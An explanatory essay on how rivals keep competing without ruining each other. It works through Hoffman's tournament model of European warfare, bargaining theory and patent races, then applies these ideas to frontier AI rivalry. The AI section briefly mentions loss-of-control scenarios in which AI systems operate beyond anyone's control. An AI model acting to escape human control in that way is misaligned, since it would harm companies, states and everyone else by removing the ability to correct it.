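# How rival powers can keep competing for a prize without destroying each other

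## What it means for rivals to compete and survive

Rivals are parties that want the same thing and spend resources to win it or to keep it from one another. They may be states that dispute a province, companies that sell to the same customers or gangs that share a city. Often no higher authority can settle the dispute and enforce the result. Economists and political scientists call this condition anarchy, by which they do not mean disorder. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1995) defined it in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown* as a system in which participants can seize and defend resources "without regulation from above". His examples in the book version (1996) include struggles between states over the globe's resources, gang warfare in Prohibition-era Chicago, claim jumpers in the California gold rush and male elephant seals that fight over females. Hirshleifer argued that such a system can be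 stable, but only in some environments.

A rivalry can go three ways. One side may leave the contest because it gives up or the other conquers it. Both may survive and keep investing round after round, which is what "sustained competition" means here. Or the contest may ruin both, leaving neither able to enjoy the prize. The usual modern example of ruin is a full nuclear exchange between two well-armed states.

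Between 1492 and 1914, Europe's rulers were almost constantly at war with one another, but no single power came to dominate the rest for good. Over the same period, Europeans conquered or colonised more than 80 percent of the world, although Europe makes up only about 8 percent of the planet's land, according to Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder*. In *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), the economic historian Philip Hoffman begins his explanation of this record with the wars Europeans fought among themselves.

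### Taking part and holding back

Any lasting rivalry raises two separate questions. Why does each side keep competing when it could stay out and save its money? And why do the rivals not destroy each other once they have armed?

In Hoffman's account, as Begovic (2016) summarises it in a review, a ruler goes to war when the prize of victory is greater than the losses from defeat plus the costs of waging the war. If the prize is smaller, the ruler does better to stay at home, and the rivalry ends if only one side is still willing to fight.

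Wars keep happening even though they are terrible, so the harm they do can't by itself explain why some rivals hold back. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) made the persistence of war the central puzzle of the subject. Fighting always involves some loss, so both sides would be better off if they could agree in advance on the result the war would have produced, and not fight. Some rivals do roughly that in an armed peace, where they arm and then divide the prize without fighting. Others fight anyway, and a theory of holding back has to explain both.

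The two questions can have different answers. Jari Eloranta (2016), in a review of *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?*, lists four conditions that kept European rulers competing: a valuable prize for the victor, similar resources and military technology on all sides, a low political cost of mobilising, and a readiness to learn from each war. None of these was a reason for peace, and several made the next war more likely. Conversely, a hegemon, a state that dominates all its neighbours, may bring peace to a region by ending the contest.

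Civil wars can also be sustained competition by the definition above, though on a smaller scale. In a ten-year civil war, both sides keep suffering losses, both survive, and neither wins, but few people who live through it would want it to continue. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) cites figures on 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, of which seventy lasted at least five years and thirty-nine at least ten. Wars between states tend to end sooner, with a mean of about fifteen months for 78 wars fought between 1816 and 1985.

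The cost of staying in the competition can also lead a rival to fight, even if it can afford to continue. Arming against a rival costs money every year. Powell points out that a state may prefer to attack if the long-run cost of deterring its rival forever exceeds the expected cost of trying to remove the threat once.

"Sustained" describes a competition without praising it. The term doesn't cover what the rivals could have done with the money instead, or how the competition affects everyone else. Europe's rulers kept one another in the contest for centuries, and Hoffman (2012), in *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, traces colonialism and the slave trade partly to the weapons technology it produced.

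The theory comes from economics, economic history and international relations. In 1954 the economist Trygve Haavelmo modelled the choice between producing goods and seizing other people's. Garfinkel and Skaperdas, in *Economics of Conflict* (2006), know of no economist who did so earlier. Hardly anyone took up the idea until Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman led a revival around 1990. The economists who followed them treat conflict as a contest in which each side spends on arms to raise its chance of winning if they fight. They may not fight, since arms also serve to deter and to bargain. In economic history, Hoffman models European warfare as a tournament, in which the hope of a large prize drives contestants to enormous effort. In international relations, Fearon and Powell explain why bargaining fails. Fearon stresses two reasons: rivals hide or exaggerate their strength to get better terms,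 and they face commitment problems, in which a bargain collapses because one side will later have the power and the motive to break it. Powell argues that large, rapid shifts in power cause several kinds of commitment problem.

### The terms of a contest

Two rivals can compete for a prize worth 100. Each decides whether to compete and, if so, how much effort to put in. The winner takes the whole prize and the loser gets nothing, but neither recovers the effort it put in. This example is enough to introduce most of the vocabulary.

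The **prize** is what the winner gains, such as territory, glory, a market, or military superiority. European powers once competed over which prince should take the Spanish throne. Fearon cites that throne as a prize that seems impossible to divide, though he is not fully convinced that it was.

A **fixed cost** is what a rival must spend to take part at all, however hard it then competes. A ruler who wants to fight at sea needs a dockyard, whether he launches two ships or fifty. In the formulas below, *b* is the fixed cost.

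A **variable cost**, written *c*, is the cost of each additional unit of effort. For a ruler building a fleet, it is the timber, guns and wages for one more ship. It also includes political resistance, so a king whose nobility and towns oppose every new tax pays more for the same fleet than a neighbour with compliant subjects.

A **sunk cost** is a cost that a rival has already paid and cannot recover by leaving. If a ruler has built a dockyard that nobody would buy, its price is sunk. He should ignore it when deciding whether to fight next year, because staying at home would not get the money back. Before he built the dockyard, the same expense was a fixed cost that he could still avoid. A newcomer must therefore weigh the price of a dockyard against the prize, while an established naval power weighs only what it still has to spend.

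The **contest function** is the rule that turns the rivals' efforts into their chances of winning. The everyday case is a raffle: whoever holds 30 of the 100 tickets has a 30 percent chance. Garfinkel and Skaperdas compare it to the production function of ordinary economics, which relates the inputs of a factory to its output. In a contest the inputs are weapons, each side uses them against the other, and out come wins and losses. If *z*₁ and *z*₂ stand for the efforts of the two rivals, the form that economists of conflict use most often gives the first rival this chance of winning:

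*p*₁ = *z*₁^*m* / (*z*₁^*m* + *z*₂^*m*)

The exponent *m* is the **decisiveness** of the contest, meaning how strongly a given advantage in effort raises the chance of winning. Suppose the first rival puts in 20 units of effort and the second puts in 10.

| Decisiveness (*m*) | Chance of the rival with 20 units | Chance of the rival with 10 units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | 41% |
| 1 (the raffle) | 67% | 33% |
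| 2 | 80% | 20% |
| 3 | 89% | 11% |

When decisiveness (*m*) is low, the outcome depends heavily on luck and the weaker side keeps a fair chance of winning, but when it is high, a modest lead almost guarantees victory. An auction is the extreme case, since a bid one pound higher wins the painting. Hirshleifer's conditions for anarchy to last include low decisiveness and incomes high enough for the contestants to survive.

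The formula depends only on the ratio of the efforts, so if both rivals double their fleets, their variable costs double but their chances of winning stay the same. This is a fair picture of many arms races, but it follows from the chosen form of the formula. In another form that economists use, the chance of winning depends on the difference between the efforts, so a gap of ten ships counts the same between small fleets as between large ones. The values of *m* in the table are illustrations, not measurements from real wars. Writing in 2006, Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no empirical estimates of contest functions.

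Put the costs and the chance of winning together, and the first rival's expected gain from competing is

100 × *p*₁ − *c* × *z*₁ − *b*.

Suppose two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each faces a fixed cost of 10 plus 1 for each unit of effort. If both put in 20 units, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50 on average. Each spends 30 in all and expects to come out 20 ahead, so taking part looks worthwhile. But this calculation does not show that either rival would stop at 20 units when a few more would improve its odds, or what happens if effort costs one of them more than the other. It also assumes that the loser survives to compete again and that the contest leaves the prize undamaged. If the rivals have to fight for the prize, they may destroy part of it. If a fight destroys 20 of the 100, both have something to lose by fighting, whoever wins.

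**Diffusion** is the spread of a technology from those who developed it to their rivals. Hoffman explains in Caltech Magazine that if two countries are at war and one works out a better way to build an armed ship, the other can imitate it. He adds that this requires countries that are small and close together. Gunpowder, however, had spread much further. It originated in China, and armies across Asia and the Middle East used it with skill before Europeans came to dominate the technology. Diffusion can keep a laggard in a contest it would otherwise abandon, and it shortens the time in which a leader could use its lead to end the contest by force.

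### Companies and states in frontier AI

The conditions that kept Europe's rulers competing can also be checked against the current rivalry over artificial intelligence. The definitions of AI terms here largely follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a research review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

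Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, and the work of building them. In training, a model learns from data as the developer's software repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numerical parameters that shape its output. Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, along with the chips, buildings and electricity that supply it. An algorithm is a set of instructions that allows an AI system to process data and perform tasks, and a more efficient one can let a model learn the same thing with less compute. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. Distillation trains a "student" model on the outputs of a more powerful "teacher", which passes on part of the teacher's ability.

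Compute matters mainly as a cost of competing. Open-weight models and distillation are ways that technology spreads between rivals, and algorithms are part of what spreads.

The rivals are companies and states. Companies compete for customers, revenue and investment. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. States compete for military superiority, economic strength, and security against other states that might develop advanced AI first. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's causes of war to states and argues that together these causes, especially commitment problems, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. The argument is a theoretical analogy, and there has been no such war to test it on,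 but it shows how much the stakes for a government can differ from those for a firm.

Companies and states compete for different prizes, so they lose in different ways. A company that runs out of money leaves the contest, and a competitor may hire its engineers and buy its data centres. Its home country may remain in the contest through other companies, so the number of surviving firms is a poor guide to the number of surviving states. Two companies can divide a market without either giving up anything vital, but two governments cannot both have military superiority. However, the same disaster could ruin them all. Bengio and colleagues describe loss of control scenarios, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Such an outcome would harm both companies and states, including any that had stayed out of the competition.

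## How fixed and variable costs decide whether both rivals stay in

Take again the two rivals who each put in 20 units of effort for a prize worth 100, at a fixed cost of 10 plus 1 per unit. If one stays at 20, the other does best to go up to about 25, which raises its chance of winning to 55 percent and its expected gain from 20 to 20.6. The first rival then has the same reason to add effort, and neither has reason to stop until both have reached 25. Each then has an even chance of winning, as it had at 20, but expects to gain 15 instead of 20.

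Garfinkel and Skaperdas solve this contest for two equal rivals and find that arming cannot settle at zero either, because if one side had no weapons, the other could take the whole prize with a handful of them. Two sides that could credibly agree to share the prize and not arm would each save the 25 they now spend on effort. Without an authority to enforce such an agreement, they spend the money on arms. Competing can therefore use up much of the prize and may leave nothing for a rival with higher costs than its opponent. Hoffman's tournament model can be used to work out when that happens.

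### Two rulers, two decisions

Hoffman used the model in his 2012 article and gives the algebra in an appendix to his 2015 book. Two rulers compete for a prize worth *P*. They first decide simultaneously whether to go to war. A ruler who chooses war pays a fixed cost *b*, which covers an army or navy and a fiscal system to fund it. Part of this cost is political, since a king who appoints his first tax collectors makes enemies before they collect any revenue.

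The rulers who have entered then choose their effort *z*, which Hoffman measures as the money value of the soldiers, ships and supplies they mobilise. Each unit of effort costs ruler 1 *c*₁ and ruler 2 *c*₂, and by convention ruler 1 has the lower cost. A ruler who stays out pays and gains nothing. If only one ruler enters, he takes the prize unopposed and spends only the fixed cost, so he gains *P* − *b*. Hoffman counts this as peace because nobody fights.

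If both enter, ruler 1 wins with probability *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂), which is the raffle with decisiveness fixed at 1. Garfinkel and Skaperdas trace one justification for this rule to an exercise in a 1992 book by Hirshleifer and Riley. Suppose each side's performance in battle equals its arms multiplied by a luck factor, and luck follows an exponential distribution, in which small values are common and very large ones rare. If the side with the better performance wins, the chances are exactly those of the raffle. This result is not evidence that luck in real wars follows an exponential distribution.

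Each ruler decides only once, at the start of his reign. Hoffman interprets this decision as a choice between being warlike and being peaceful for the whole reign. He argues that this pattern fits many early modern rulers, from Chinese emperors to European kings, even though real kings went in and out of wars for decades.

A harder objection is that kings who think of their heirs might take turns. One dynasty could concede the prize in odd generations and the other in even ones, and neither would need to mobilise. Hoffman answers that rulers cannot take turns with prizes such as glory or victory over enemies of the faith, because they have to fight to win them. He adds that foreign policy changed greatly from one ruler to the next. The argument from glory does not cover a prize such as a province, which can change hands without a battle, and Hoffman accepts that other outcomes became possible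 once glory had lost its importance in the nineteenth century.

### How much effort, and who enters

Ruler 1 wants to make his expected gain as large as possible:

*P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂) − *c*₁*z*₁ − *b*

He adds effort as long as one more unit brings in more than it costs him. The return on an extra unit is *P* multiplied by the rise in his chance of winning, and it shrinks as he adds more. Ruler 2 reasons in the same way, so both stop when

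*P* × *z*₂/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₁ and *P* × *z*₁/(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² = *c*₂.

Dividing one equation by the other gives *z*₁/*z*₂ = *c*₂/*c*₁. A ruler whose costs are half as high as his opponent's mobilises twice as much. Adding the two equations gives the total effort *Z*:

*Z* = *P*/(*c*₁ + *c*₂)

Ruler 1's chance of winning is then *c*₂/(*c*₁ + *c*₂), and ruler 2's is *c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂). If we put these values back into the expected gain, it reduces to something very simple. Before the fixed cost, each ruler can expect the prize multiplied by the square of his chance of winning. With an even chance he keeps a quarter of the prize's value, and with a chance of 40 percent only 16 percent of it. Ruler 2 has the lower chance, so he is the one who may not cover the fixed cost. He enters only if *P* × (*c*₁/(*c*₁ + *c*₂))² is at least *b*, which we can rearrange as

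*P* ≥ *b*(1 + *c*₂/*c*₁)².

This is the condition for both rulers to enter. The table applies it to a prize of 100, a fixed cost of 10 and a stronger ruler whose variable cost is 1.

| | Weaker ruler's cost 1 | Weaker ruler's cost 1.5 | Weaker ruler's cost 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest prize at which both enter | 40 | 62.5 | 122.5 |
| Efforts | 25 and 25 | 24 and 16 | none |
| Chances of winning | 50% and 50% | 60% and 40% | stronger ruler unopposed |
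| Net expected gains | 15 and 15 | 26 and 6 | 90 and 0 |

In the middle column, both rulers have a variable cost of 24, because the stronger uses 24 units at 1 each and the weaker uses 16 at 1.5 each. The stronger ruler's 60 percent chance of winning is worth 60, which leaves him 26 after his variable cost and the fixed cost of 10. The weaker ruler's chance is worth 40, which leaves him 6 after the same costs, so it makes sense for him to fight even though he will probably lose.

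In the right-hand column, the weaker ruler has a variable cost of 2.5. He would win 29 percent of the time and could expect 8.2 before the fixed cost, which is 10. His expected winnings fall below the fixed cost once his variable cost exceeds about 2.16. Hoffman's example is the Dutch Republic, where political obstacles and economic trouble made taxes hard to raise in the eighteenth century, and where merchants who preferred neutrality often had a say in foreign policy. It had 51 years of peace in the 1700s, compared with 10 in the 1600s.

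When the prize is too small for two rulers but worth more than the fixed cost, Hoffman gives it to the ruler with the lower variable cost. This is a natural guess, but it doesn't follow from the algebra when the prize is very small. With variable costs of 1 and 1.5 and a prize below about 28, even the ruler with the lower cost could not cover his fixed cost in a fight, so he would stay out if he were sure that his opponent would enter.

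### Why similar costs matter more than low ones

Both rivals stay in only if the prize is worth enough relative to the fixed cost, and the required multiple rises with the gap between their variable costs. Equal rivals need a prize worth four times the fixed cost. If one side's variable cost is double the other's, the prize must be worth nine times the fixed cost, and if it is triple, sixteen times. A valuable prize and a low fixed cost therefore make the condition easier to meet. Similar variable costs also help, because they give the weaker side a decent chance of winning and a reasonable return on what it spends.

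The general level of variable costs doesn't affect who enters. Doubling both rulers' costs, from 1 and 1.5 to 2 and 3, leaves their chances of winning and their expected gains unchanged, but it cuts their total effort from 40 units to 20. In Hoffman's account, similar costs explain why rulers fought at all, and low costs explain why they put in so much effort, which drove improvements in weapons.

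A state can also be too small to take part, however willing its subjects are. Hoffman therefore caps the resources each ruler can mobilise, with a higher cap for large economies and for states that can borrow. In the example with costs of 1 and 1.5, suppose the ruler with the lower cost governs a small country and can mobilise at most 10 units. His chance of winning drops from 60 to 39 percent and total effort falls from 40 to about 26, though both rulers still enter. If his cap were below roughly 0.8 units, he would stay out and only his larger neighbour would enter.

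The weaker side may enter a contest it would otherwise avoid if staying out is dangerous. So far, we have assumed that a ruler who stays at home loses nothing. Hoffman shows that if he would instead lose territory for failing to defend himself, we can subtract that loss from the fixed cost. In the right-hand column of the table, a loss of only 2 lowers the fixed cost to 8 and the required prize from 122.5 to 98, so the weaker ruler now fights. This may explain one of the exceptions Hoffman mentions, England's declaration of war on the much larger kingdom of Spain. Queen Elizabeth believed that her regime was at stake and that it was better to strike before Spain overwhelmed her allies in the Netherlands.

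Hoffman concedes that nobody can observe the variable cost directly, since much of it is political. He looks instead for tax revolts, elites who resist or defect, and low taxes in wartime. Low taxes count as a sign because the algebra implies that, of two rulers at war with each other, the one who mobilises less has the higher variable cost. The comparison works best between opponents in the same war, because they are fighting for the same prize. It is weaker between different wars, and Hoffman acknowledges that a ruler may also tax lightly because the prize is small or because his enemy's costs are different. If low taxes were the only evidence of a high political cost, using that cost to explain low taxes would be circular, so the argument depends in good part on the revolts and defections.

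### More than two rulers

Hoffman's model has only two rulers, though Europe had many. He replies that its insights still hold with more rulers, because what matters is that at least two are willing to fight. He cites Fullerton and McAfee (1999), whose *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments* shows that the designer of such a tournament can obtain any given total effort most cheaply with only two contestants. This result is more useful for explaining how much the rivals spend in total than for explaining who stays in, because nobody designed Europe's wars or picked the entrants.

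The number of rivals does matter for entry. By the same calculation, each of *n* equal rulers gains *P*/*n*² before subtracting the fixed cost. A prize of 100 is then worth 25 to each of two rulers, about 11 to each of three and about 6 to each of four. If the fixed cost is 10, three equal rulers can each come out ahead, but four cannot. A rising fixed cost therefore reduces the number of rivals before it leaves only one.

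The model has no alliances either. Hoffman takes alliances sealed by marriage long before a war as given, and treats the rest as another way to mobilise resources, which leaves the model unchanged as long as the variable cost stays constant. He also observes that alliances kept small states such as Portugal and the Netherlands from being absorbed by large neighbours. This is a considerable exception if the question is which states survive, because the model can describe a war between two coalitions quite well without explaining why a minor member of one of them survived.

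### After the fixed cost is sunk

Hoffman gives two reasons why fixed costs were low for the major powers of western Europe. The more important one, in his view, is that these states were small and close together, so a ruler usually didn't have to assemble a huge invasion force before the fighting began (the Spanish Armada was an exception). The other is that many rulers came to the throne after their predecessors had sent out the tax collectors, built the dockyards and set up a system for drafting soldiers, so much of the fixed cost was already sunk.

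With variable costs of 1 and 1.5, the weaker ruler expects to gain 16 before the fixed cost, so he enters only if the fixed cost is at most 16. At a fixed cost of 20, he stays out. But if his grandfather had already spent the 20, he would compete, because he could expect 16 from competing and nothing from leaving. The dynasty would expect to end up 4 worse off than if it had never built anything, but it would be 20 worse off if he left.

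So two pairs of states with the same prize and the same costs can have different outcomes, with one pair remaining rivals and one state dominating in the other, because of what an earlier generation happened to build.

If the whole fixed cost is sunk, the weaker ruler in this model never leaves, because his expected gain is the prize times the square of his chance of winning, which is always above zero. Even if his variable cost were nine times his opponent's, he would keep a force of one unit, win one time in ten and come out 1 ahead on average. He stays partly because the raffle rule gives even a small effort some chance, and partly because the model assumes that losing brings no extra penalty. A more decisive contest or a more dangerous defeat could still make him leave.

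In practice, few costs are completely sunk. If the grandson could sell the dockyard and its ships for 18, he would do better to sell than to stay for an expected 16. The same reasoning applies if he can rent them out, because he gives up the rent every year he uses them himself. Early modern Europe had a busy market in weapons and military skills, so a ruler could turn guns into cash more easily than a fortress or a corps of tax officials.

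Equipment also wears out. Hoffman describes shipworms that ate through the hulls of British warships in the Caribbean, and a navy that does not replace such ships soon runs out of them. Suppose that the 20 buys a fleet that lasts five reigns if each ruler spends 4 on replacements. Each ruler can still avoid this fixed cost of 4, but it is well below 16, so he pays it and stays in. If the fleet lasts only one reign, the next ruler faces the whole 20 again, as a newcomer would. A sunk cost keeps a rival in the contest for roughly as long as the assets remain useful, and that period can end because the ships wear out or because a new design makes them worthless.

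The stronger side may also make it harder for its rival to stay in. In an extension of the model, Hoffman assumes that rulers learn from war how to raise revenue at less political cost, and that neither can copy the other's political skills. The ruler who started with the lower cost spends more on war and so learns more. If his successor then builds a bigger army, navy or tax administration before the next contest, the other side's fixed cost rises, and the dockyard it inherited may no longer be enough.

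### Who gained and who paid

The model includes only the ruler's costs, not those of his subjects. One of Hoffman's two main explanations for the constant wars of early modern Europe is that rulers enjoyed the glory and reputation of victory, while the costs fell mostly on people outside the elite, who paid the taxes or served as conscripts and had little political voice. (The other, that rivals could not divide prizes such as glory, concerns bargaining.) Governments put between 40 and 80 percent of their budgets directly into the military, while Versailles absorbed less than 2 percent of Louis XIV's tax revenue. Before the eighteenth century, undisciplined troops also did great damage in their own countries, which was not recorded in any budget.

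Suppose each king bears only half of what a unit of effort costs his country. The kings' variable costs are still 1 and 1.5 per unit, so their countries' are 2 and 3. The kings mobilise 24 and 16 units and expect to gain 26 and 6. This effort costs their countries 96 in total, and fixed costs add another 20. Since the prize is worth 100, the two countries together lose 16 in a war from which both kings expect to gain.

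If the kings had borne the full variable cost, they would have halved their efforts but still fought, because the ratio of their costs would have been the same. A bias that both rulers share in their variable costs therefore makes wars bigger but not more likely. Wars do become more likely if the bias also affects the other terms of the entry condition, for example if the king counts glory as part of the prize or his subjects bear part of the fixed cost. Both seem to have been common in early modern Europe. Nobles often favoured war because military service was their traditional vocation, and merchants in the maritime states hoped for commercial advantage, so a king who wanted to fight could usually find support among the people whose opposition he had most reason to fear.

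Kings also risked little by losing. Hoffman counted how often a major power's sovereign lost his position after a defeat, through exile, imprisonment, execution or the like. Leaving out civil wars, he found no case among the major western European powers between 1498 and 1789. For 1790 to 1920, the share of defeats after which the sovereign lost his position ranges from none in Great Britain to half in Sweden and the Netherlands. In the model, a penalty on the loser adds the same amount to the prize and to the fixed cost, and the fixed cost weighs more heavily on the weaker side. With costs of 1 and 1.5, a personal penalty of just over 7 would keep the weaker king at home. The safety of defeated monarchs therefore helped keep both sides in the contest.

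Hoffman argues that kings had reason to avoid waste even though they were spending other people's money, because squandered taxes and dead veterans would have raised their own cost of mobilising the next unit of military effort. If kings had been wasteful, the model would overstate how carefully they chose their effort. As evidence of their care, he notes that procurement officials watched prices closely and that rulers founded hospitals for their troops. A king who spent carefully on his army could still ruin his country.

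*War as a Redistributive Problem* (2021) argues that a ruler's bias leads to war only where it is hard to transfer gains and losses within a country. If a war costs the taxpayers 50 and gives the king a benefit worth 30, they could offer him 40 to stay at home, and everyone would be better off. As long as such payments are easy, it shouldn't matter how much more influence the king has than the people who bear the burden. Where they are hard, the decision depends both on who has influence and on whom the state can most easily make pay. Such payments seem to have been hard in early modern Europe, where tax laws differed from province to province, the privileged often escaped taxation altogether, and peasants had no obvious way to pay a king to give up his pursuit of glory.

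## How copying keeps rivals level

In the examples so far, the rulers fight every war with the same weapons. In practice, each war taught commanders which guns, ships and formations worked, and the next reign could build on those lessons. Economists call this learning by doing, because the improvement comes from using a technology, without separate research. If one side learns faster, a gap can open between two rulers who began with similar costs, and after enough wars the weaker one may no longer find it worthwhile to compete. The size of the gap depends mostly on how easily each can copy the other.

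### Innovation as a series of draws

Hoffman treats learning by doing as a kind of lottery. Each unit of effort a ruler puts into war gives him one draw from a range of possible innovations, from no improvement to the most that current knowledge allows. Only the best draw matters, because he can use the best gun and ignore the others. A ruler who puts in more effort gets more draws and can expect a better result.

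The arithmetic is simplest if every value in the range is equally likely (a uniform distribution). One draw then lands halfway up the range on average. Two draws split the range into three parts that are equal on average, so the higher draw lands two-thirds of the way up on average. By the same reasoning, the best of *Z* draws lands on average *Z*/(*Z* + 1) of the way up. Three draws reach 75 percent and nine reach 90 percent, so each further draw adds less.

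The rulers with variable costs of 1 and 1.5 mobilise 24 and 16 units for a prize of 100. With one draw per unit, they would almost reach the maximum in a single war, so this example assumes that a draw takes eight units. They then have three draws and two draws, and the best of the five should be five-sixths of the maximum, or 83 percent. If the maximum doubles effectiveness, one ship in the next war is worth 1.83 old ones.

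In this model, nobody learns without a war. Doubling both rulers' costs would halve their effort and therefore their draws, lowering the expected best to 71 percent. A king who had to split his budget equally between guns and mounted archers would also lose half his draws on guns.

### Why old technologies stop improving

Suppose both heirs can use the best innovation from the last war, whichever side found it. They make five more draws from the same range, and a new draw helps only if it beats what they already have. The best of ten draws averages 91 percent of the maximum, and the best of fifteen averages 94 percent. The first war therefore added 83 percentage points, the second 8 and the third 3. Hoffman's formula for later rounds rises faster, to 97 percent after two wars, because each war in effect closes five-sixths of the remaining distance. In both calculations, progress slows as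 the technology approaches its limit. Hoffman gives archers on horseback as an example of an old technology with little left to learn, and gunpowder as an example of a new one.

Progress can continue if the limits of knowledge move outward. In Hoffman's version of this case, the best innovation from each war becomes the bottom of a new range of the same width. Five draws then improve on that innovation by 83 percent of the range's width in each war, no matter how many wars came before.

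The uniform distribution is only a convenience. With any distribution that has an upper limit, more spending raises the expected best result, but the gains shrink towards zero as long as the limit stays fixed.

### When one side cannot copy the other

So far, each heir has been able to copy whatever his predecessor's enemy invented. Both sides' effectiveness then rises by the same factor, so the odds in the next war stay the same. If the prize and the costs also stay the same, two rulers who found war worthwhile once will find it worthwhile every time.

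Hoffman relaxes this assumption with a number *f*, between 0 and 1, that measures how easy copying is. A ruler benefits from all of his own side's draws and a fraction *f* of the enemy's. In the example, with three draws on one side and two on the other, the expected results of the first war are as follows.

| Ease of copying (*f*) | Stronger ruler's best innovation | Weaker ruler's best innovation |
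|---|---|---|
| 0 (none) | 75% of the maximum | 67% of the maximum |
| 0.5 | 80% | 78% |
| 1 (complete) | 83% | 83% |

Better weapons work like a lower variable cost in this model, because a ruler whose ships are 1.75 times as effective needs fewer of them for the same fighting power. Without copying, the ruler who already had the lower cost makes more draws, so his cost of fighting power falls further. After one war, the weaker ruler's cost is about 1.58 times his opponent's, up from 1.5.

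Whether the gap eventually drives the weaker ruler out depends on how innovations build on one another. If the limit of knowledge is fixed, the gap closes by itself because both rulers approach the same limit. After ten wars, they would be at about 97 and 95 percent of it. If each side's range instead moves up by a fixed step from its own last innovation, the absolute gap keeps growing, but the stronger ruler's weapons never become more than about 1.13 times as effective as the weaker ruler's. The smallest prize at which both enter rises from 62.5 to about 72, so the weaker ruler still competes for a prize of 100.

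The weaker ruler does drop out if gains compound, that is, if each war multiplies the effectiveness a side already has. The stronger ruler's advantage then grows by about 5 percent per war. With average luck, the weaker ruler fights eight wars and stays home for the ninth, because by then he would fight only for a prize above 100. If he could copy half of what his enemy learned, he would last nearly thirty wars, and if he could copy all of it, he would never have to drop out.

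Once the weaker ruler drops out, the stronger one has nobody to fight and so stops learning, and his lead stops growing. The weaker ruler could return if the prize grew or if he found a way to copy the stronger ruler's weapons in peacetime. Hoffman argues that copying was hard in the early modern world mainly because of distance and because only a whole team of people could bring the necessary skills.

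### Why a small lead can end a patent race

In a patent race, firms compete to make a discovery, and the first to succeed takes most or all of the reward. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) shows that a tiny head start can be enough to make a rival drop out. In the paper's first model, a firm's chance of making the discovery grows with the time it has spent on research. One firm alone could expect a profit, but two would both expect a loss if they carried on until one of them succeeded. If one firm starts slightly earlier, the other gives up at once, even though discovery depends partly on luck and the follower might have won.

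As both firms gain experience, the leader is the first to have enough to break even with both still competing. From then on it will certainly stay in the race. The follower, with less experience, would still expect a loss and would have to quit. Since the follower can foresee this, it has no reason to pay for the research leading up to that point. Economists call this preemption, because the leader's position keeps its rival out without further effort.

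The follower has a reason to continue only if it can leapfrog the leader, meaning overtake it in accumulated knowledge. Fudenberg and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. Research may have two stages, such as a preliminary invention and then a patentable design, and a follower that is lucky in the first stage can jump ahead. Or each firm may learn of the other's progress only after a delay, so a follower can gain ground before the leader notices.

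In their model of the delay, firms advance by zero, one or two steps per period towards a finishing line. Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 10 and a double step costs 24. If the leader has one step left and the follower has two, the leader would prefer to save money by taking a single step. But if the follower were sure of that, it would take a double step and draw level, which would give it an even chance of the patent. So both have to be unpredictable. The leader takes a double step 52 percent of the time, while the follower quits 72 percent of the time and otherwise takes a double step. A follower that is two steps behind always quits, and the leader then finishes with single steps. The shorter the delay in seeing a rival's progress, the smaller the gap at which the follower gives up.

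Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, model a race in which two players take turns choosing how far to advance. They find that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition affects the winner only in the first stage, if at all, when it may have to hurry to get far enough ahead that its rival gives up. The lead it needs depends on the distance left and on how much each player values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress. A player that is further from the finish can therefore make its rival give up if it values the prize more.

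The follower's position is less hopeless in later models, where luck plays a larger part. Harris and Vickers (1987), in *Racing with Uncertainty*, find that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that efforts rise as the gap narrows. Grossman and Shapiro (1987), in *Dynamic R&D Competition*, report the same pattern in a two-stage race, where both firms step up their research if the follower catches up. The pattern is milder in Hoffman's tournament, where both rulers spend less on effort the more their variable costs differ.

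The tournament goes on for centuries while the patent race ends at the start because the models make different assumptions. In the first patent model, the prize is too small to support two competitors. Hoffman's weaker ruler also stays out under that condition. A patent is also awarded only once, whereas each new pair of rulers has a new prize to fight for. Finally, firms look ahead to the end of the race, while Hoffman's rulers consider only their own reigns.

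Copying affects whether a lead lasts more than any of these. The racing firms keep what they learn to themselves, so a lead carries over from one period to the next. When copying is complete, Hoffman's rulers start every war with equal technology. If the follower in the step-by-step race could copy the leader's progress before each new period, it would never be two steps behind. But the leader would then be paying for steps that its rival got free, so it might choose not to take them.

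### When copying is too easy

In Hoffman's model of learning by doing, copying can keep rivals level without discouraging innovation, because rulers spend money to win the war they are in. Innovation is a by-product of that spending, so a ruler would mobilise the same force even if his enemy's heir were certain to copy every improvement. When a ruler has to pay for research separately, however, he must consider what he will gain from it before others copy it.

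Suppose two equal rulers compete for a prize of 100, with variable costs of 1 and a fixed cost of 10. Each expects 25 before the fixed cost. One of them can spend 5 on developing a gun that makes his forces one and a half times as effective. If his rival has no such gun in the next war, his chance of winning rises to 60 percent and his expected gain before the fixed cost rises to 36, which is 11 more for the 5 he spent. If the rival copies the gun before the war, they are back at even odds and 25 each, and the inventor is 5 worse off than if he had not developed it.

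Economists call knowledge that leaks to others a spillover. Marco Ceccagnoli cites Spence's *Cost Reduction, Competition, and Industry Performance* (1984), a study of firms that spend money to lower their costs, for the argument that spillovers can weaken the incentive to innovate among firms too. Firms should usually lose less of that incentive than armies do, because two firms with the same cheaper process may both earn more than before, while two armies with the same new gun have the same odds as before. Ceccagnoli also tested a model on a 1994 survey of industrial research in the United States and found that imitation by innovating rivals discouraged a firm's research less when more of its other rivals did not innovate.

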